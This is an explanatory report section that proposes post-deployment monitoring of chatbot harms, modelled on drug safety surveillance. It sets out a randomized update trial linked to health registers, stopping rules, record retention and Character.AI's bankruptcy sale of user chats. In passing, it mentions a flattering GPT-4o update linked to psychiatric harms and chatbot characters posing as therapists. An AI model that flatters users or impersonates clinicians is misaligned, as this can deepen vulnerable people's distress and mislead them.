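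The gaps are especially wide for what NIST calls "large-scale impacts", the effects of AI on people's lives in general. NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, lists the lack of metrics for AI's benefits to people among the main problems. Without such metrics, researchers can't calculate a net effect. Rao and colleagues also limited their study to AI systems and the components that interact directly with them, leaving out economic trends and social indicators such as suicide rates and fraud losses. That limit is sensible for a study of engineering practice, but it excludes the data most relevant to diffuse harm.

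In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should link data on where companies deploy models, how people use them and what happens afterwards. They see drug regulation as a partly successful precedent.

### How drug regulators use reports and health records

Britain set up a scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, for doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs. Such spontaneous reports can alert a regulator to an injury that nobody thought to look for. They are much less useful for estimating how common the injury is, because most cases go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

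The other method is active surveillance, in which researchers routinely search health records for a chosen outcome. In 2007, three years after rofecoxib left the market, the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system for this, now called Sentinel. Insurers and hospital networks keep their own patients' records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends each the same program, which they run before returning mainly totals. The agency can therefore study many millions of patients without collecting all their records in one place.

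The FDA used both methods for dabigatran, a blood thinner it approved in 2010. It soon received many reports of serious bleeding, but it could not tell from them whether dabigatran was riskier than warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors tend to report more problems with new drugs, and warfarin also causes bleeding. The FDA then searched insurance records and found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A larger FDA study of older patients later found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain but more in the stomach and intestines.

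AI would need the same combination of a reporting scheme and searches of health records. Reports from doctors, relatives and users could pick up harms that nobody expected, and the searches could show whether those harms had become more common. The biggest difference is who holds the record of exposure. Pharmacies record which drug a patient received, at what dose and when, but for AI the equivalent information is held by chatbot companies. Hospitals hold the diagnoses, so someone would have to connect the two sets of records.

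### The records researchers would need

Researchers first need an agreed definition of a case. Trained raters often disagreed about whether people in the Human Line Project's accounts had developed a new mental illness, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Vanderbilt all counted different things. For psychiatric emergencies, a case could be an unplanned hospital visit with a diagnosis of psychosis, mania or self-harm. The definition should not include chatbot use, because doctors ask about it more often when chatbots are in the news. Researchers can find out separately which patients used a chatbot.

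Monitoring would need exposure counts, because without them growth in use can look like growth in danger. The incident databases and SB 243 both have this problem. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask for the number of users, the total volume of use, and use by region and by purpose, such as therapy. Companies may object that competitors could exploit these figures, but a regulator could publish them a few months late with little effect on health research.

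Dated records of model versions would help explain clusters like the one in mid-2025, when a flattering update, a new memory feature and rapid growth coincided. Companies should record changes to the model, its standing instructions and the software that detects distress, and keep a working copy of each version. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. With a saved copy, a company could withdraw a dangerous model at once and still let investigators test it. Storage costs little, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up only a few terabytes.

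Outcome data would fill the largest gap in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI could see the conversations but not what people did afterwards. Hospitals could supply this data for mental health. For misuse, police forms and breach reports could include a question about traces of AI. Researchers studying persuasion would need to survey the same people repeatedly, ideally with chat histories that participants donate.

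Independent access matters because many of the best figures on harmful conversations come from the companies that make the chatbots. Under the EU code, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can use this access to establish how a model behaves, but the code does not give them a right to study users' conversations or health.

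### A worked example: a chatbot update and psychiatric emergencies

Suppose a company plans an update that makes its chatbot warmer and more willing to discuss personal problems, and a government wants to know whether the update causes psychiatric emergencies. Researchers could recruit adult users in the Nordic countries, which have national health registers, and link their chatbot accounts to their health records with their consent.

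The company would randomly choose half the participants to receive the update immediately and give it to the others eight weeks later. Seasonal changes or news stories should affect both groups equally. The main outcome would be a person's first psychiatric emergency during those eight weeks.

At an assumed rate of 300 psychiatric emergencies per 100,000 people a year, the trial would need these numbers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise, allowing for four checks of the data along the way:

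| Rise in psychiatric emergencies | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 61,000 |
| 50 percent | 200,000 |
| 20 percent | 1.1 million |
| 10 percent | 4.3 million |

Detecting a 20 percent rise would require about one in ten Nordic adults to take part. That may be possible for the most popular chatbots, but smaller companies would need longer trials or could detect only larger effects.

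#### Linking accounts to health records

Researchers could link the records without reading any conversations:

1. The company and the health register use the same secret key to turn each participant's identifying details into a code.
2. The company sends the codes to a national statistics office, along with the group each person is in.
3. The register sends the office its codes and the dates of any psychiatric emergencies.
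4. The office, which does not have the key, matches the codes and publishes only the totals for each group.

The company would not learn who had fallen ill, and hospitals would not learn who used the chatbot. The secret key is essential because, if a publicly known formula alone turned phone numbers into codes, anyone with the list could run every possible number through it and identify the participants.

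Some matches would fail because people give companies old phone numbers or false birth dates. If this happened equally in both groups, the trial would lose cases but would not favour either group. Wrong matches would make a harm look smaller. If 10 percent of participants were matched with somebody else's health record, a 20 percent rise in the harm would look like about 18 percent.

This design answers much of the objection that monitoring means surveillance of private conversations. But even a list of people who use a particular chatbot is sensitive, and a later government might want to use the system for something else. A law could forbid other uses and require the office to delete the codes after the trial. If emergencies did increase, researchers would need to read conversations to find out why, and they could ask the affected patients for permission.

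#### When to stop

An independent board would check the totals every two weeks. It would pause the update if the difference between the groups' emergencies, with more in the updated group, exceeded this limit:

limit = 2.36 × √(total emergencies in both groups)

The usual multiplier for a single check is 1.96. If the board used it for four checks, the risk of at least one false alarm in either direction would be about 13 percent, because a large difference could arise by chance at each check. The higher multiplier keeps that risk at 5 percent.

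With 1.1 million people in each group, the board would expect about 125 emergencies per group in the first two weeks if the update had no effect. The limit would be a difference of about 37. If the update doubled the rate, the difference would be around 125, and the board would almost certainly detect it at the first check. A 20 percent rise would usually take longer to detect. By the eighth week it would produce about 100 extra emergencies, compared with a limit of 79. This assumes that hospitals send their data within days. If the data took three weeks to arrive, the first check would happen in week five.

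If the updated group had far fewer emergencies, the board could use the same rule to end the comparison and give everyone the new version.

#### What the trial could miss

An average can hide harm to a small group. If the update tripled the risk for 1 percent of users, and their risk had been average before, total emergencies would rise by only 2 percent. If their risk had already been ten times the average for other users, the total would rise by about 18 percent. The researchers should therefore announce in advance that they will analyze people with previous psychiatric treatment separately.

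Eight weeks is also too short for harms that develop slowly. The company could keep a small random group on the old version for a year, but this raises an ethical problem if the update includes a safeguard.

It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard that researchers already know is effective, but not to delay a change when nobody knows whether it helps or harms. Companies often release updates gradually anyway, and the EU code suggests gradual release as a safety measure. Choosing the order at random would not lengthen the average wait. If a safeguard is urgent, the company should give it to everyone at once and accept the weaker evidence from comparing emergencies before and after the release.

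People should also know that they are taking part in an experiment. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to study their emotions, and many people were angry when they learned about it two years later. Asking for consent would make the participants less typical, since people with paranoia may refuse to link their records. The two groups would still be comparable, because people would be randomly assigned to them after consenting.

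Routine monitoring would sometimes flag harmless updates. If a company tested 20 updates a year for five outcomes each, and each test had a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly suggesting harm, it could expect two or three false alarms a year. After an alarm, the company should therefore pause the update and run a second study, and withdraw the update permanently only if that study confirms the result.

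### Companies that would rather not look

A company that searches for harm may produce evidence against itself. Adam Raine's parents rely partly on warnings that OpenAI's software allegedly generated. A company that had never built such software would have had no warnings to hand over, and it might appear safer than a competitor that looked carefully and published what it found. Competitive pressure was one of the barriers that practitioners described to Rao and colleagues.

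A duty on every company with more than a certain number of users would remove much of this disadvantage. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has also made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts this will always hold in practice. Complete immunity for reported harms would go too far, because it would give companies less reason to prevent them. Lawmakers could protect the act of reporting and leave companies liable for what they did before and after it.

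Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. If companies paid a levy to a regulator that chose the researchers, a researcher who found harm would not risk losing a client.

### Attackers outside any company's view

The trial design requires a company to know its users and control which version they get, so it would not work for attackers who run freely downloadable models on their own computers. Stricter monitoring of commercial chatbots could push attackers towards these models. Companies might then ban fewer accounts for misuse while attacks continued at the same rate.

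To monitor misuse, governments would have to start from the victims. Every month, investigators could check a random sample of breaches for traces of AI. Security researchers could also set up decoy computers that look vulnerable and record what intruders do. Over time, these measurements could show whether AI-assisted attacks were becoming more common, but not how many would have happened without AI.

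### Who should examine an anomaly

Good data would not have helped Columbia's crew if the same managers had interpreted it. Those managers were responsible for the next launch and could decline to seek images without explaining why. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to decide what counted as an anomaly and to approve any exception to technical requirements. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

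A similar body for AI would need a duty to examine any result beyond an agreed limit and the power to order further tests. Its staff should not report to the people who want to release the product. If it decided not to act, it should have to record its reasons.

The EU's AI Office already has some of the necessary powers. When a company develops both a chatbot and its underlying model, the office can order it to provide access and preserve data, and can appoint independent experts. But these powers are for enforcing the AI Act, and an update could increase psychiatric emergencies without breaking any of the Act's rules. When a national authority asks for an investigation of a suspected violation, the office has up to four months to decide whether to act, and a chatbot company could release several updates in that time.

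An independent body can also be too cautious. The public may blame it for an emergency it failed to prevent, but few people will notice the benefits lost when it delays an update. It should therefore have to estimate those lost benefits whenever it orders a pause.

### Character.AI's chat records

Evidence about slow harms has to survive until someone knows what to look for, but the company that holds it may close before then. Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported that the company had stored every exchange on its servers.

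The attorneys general objected that the sale would give a buyer users' intimate conversations without limiting how it could use them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The records also included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. According to the states, the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

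A Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

On December 2, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling to a data buyer, saying that the new owner would run the service and users would keep their chat histories. Accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

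Excluding minors' conversations from the transfer protects their privacy, but it leaves the company that will run the service without some of the most important evidence. The announcement does not mention who will keep the minors' records, or for how long. Adults' conversations, by contrast, will pass to an owner they did not choose.

Companies could avoid part of this conflict by keeping different records for different periods. Old models, update dates and user totals contain little or no personal information, so an independent archive could hold them for decades. The AI Act requires a foreign developer's European representative to keep a model's technical documentation for ten years after release. The cancers caused by DES took about twenty years to appear, so ten years would be too short for a comparable harm.

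Keeping users' conversations is harder to justify. An independent body could store an encrypted random sample from users who consent, release it only for approved studies, and delete it on a fixed date. The sample would remain available if the company went bankrupt. But any store of private conversations can leak, and a random sample would probably miss the rare cases that matter most in court. Judges can order companies to preserve particular records for those cases.

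### Acting early or waiting for proof

Even with all these records, someone would often have to decide whether to act before the evidence was clear. Waiting can leave people exposed to a harmful product, as happened with rofecoxib, but acting early can take away a useful one.

In July 1999, US health officials recommended suspending RotaShield, a new vaccine against a severe diarrhoeal disease in infants, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction. Later studies confirmed that the vaccine caused it, in roughly one in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. But the disease was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Replacements did not arrive until 2006.

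Whether to pause an update depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on how likely the update is to be harmful. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot update causes 50 extra psychiatric emergencies a week, and an 80 percent chance that it prevents five. Pausing it for eight weeks would avoid an expected 80 emergencies (0.2 × 50 × 8) but fail to prevent an expected 32 (0.8 × 5 × 8). The pause would be worthwhile even though the update is probably beneficial. If the update had an 80 percent chance of preventing 15 emergencies a week instead, the pause would fail to prevent an expected 96 and do more harm than good.

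Early action can also destroy the evidence needed to prove harm. Once a company withdraws an update from everyone, researchers can no longer compare people who have it with people who don't. OpenAI was right to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update quickly. But if it had released the update in random order and recorded who received it when, researchers could still have compared the two groups' health afterwards. After only a few days of exposure, though, they could have detected only a large effect.

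Bradford Hill suggested that how much evidence we need should depend on the action. He thought relatively slight evidence was enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoyed. By the same reasoning, a company needs little evidence to delay an update for two weeks, because users can keep the version they have. A regulator would need much more before taking a chatbot away from millions of people, some of whom use it to cope with depression.
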